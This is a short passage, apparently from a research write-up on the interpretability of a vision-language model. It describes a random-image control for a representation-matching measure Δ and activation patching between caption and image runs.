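A low Δ needs a control, however, because both versions contain the same question. Two questions about the color of a bus may be neighbors in both sets whatever the pictures show. Pairing each question with a random image and measuring Δ again shows how much of the match comes from the question alone. As with a probe, a match that survives this control does not show that the model uses the shared information. Patching the caption run's vector into the image run, with a caption that names a different animal,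 would test whether it does.
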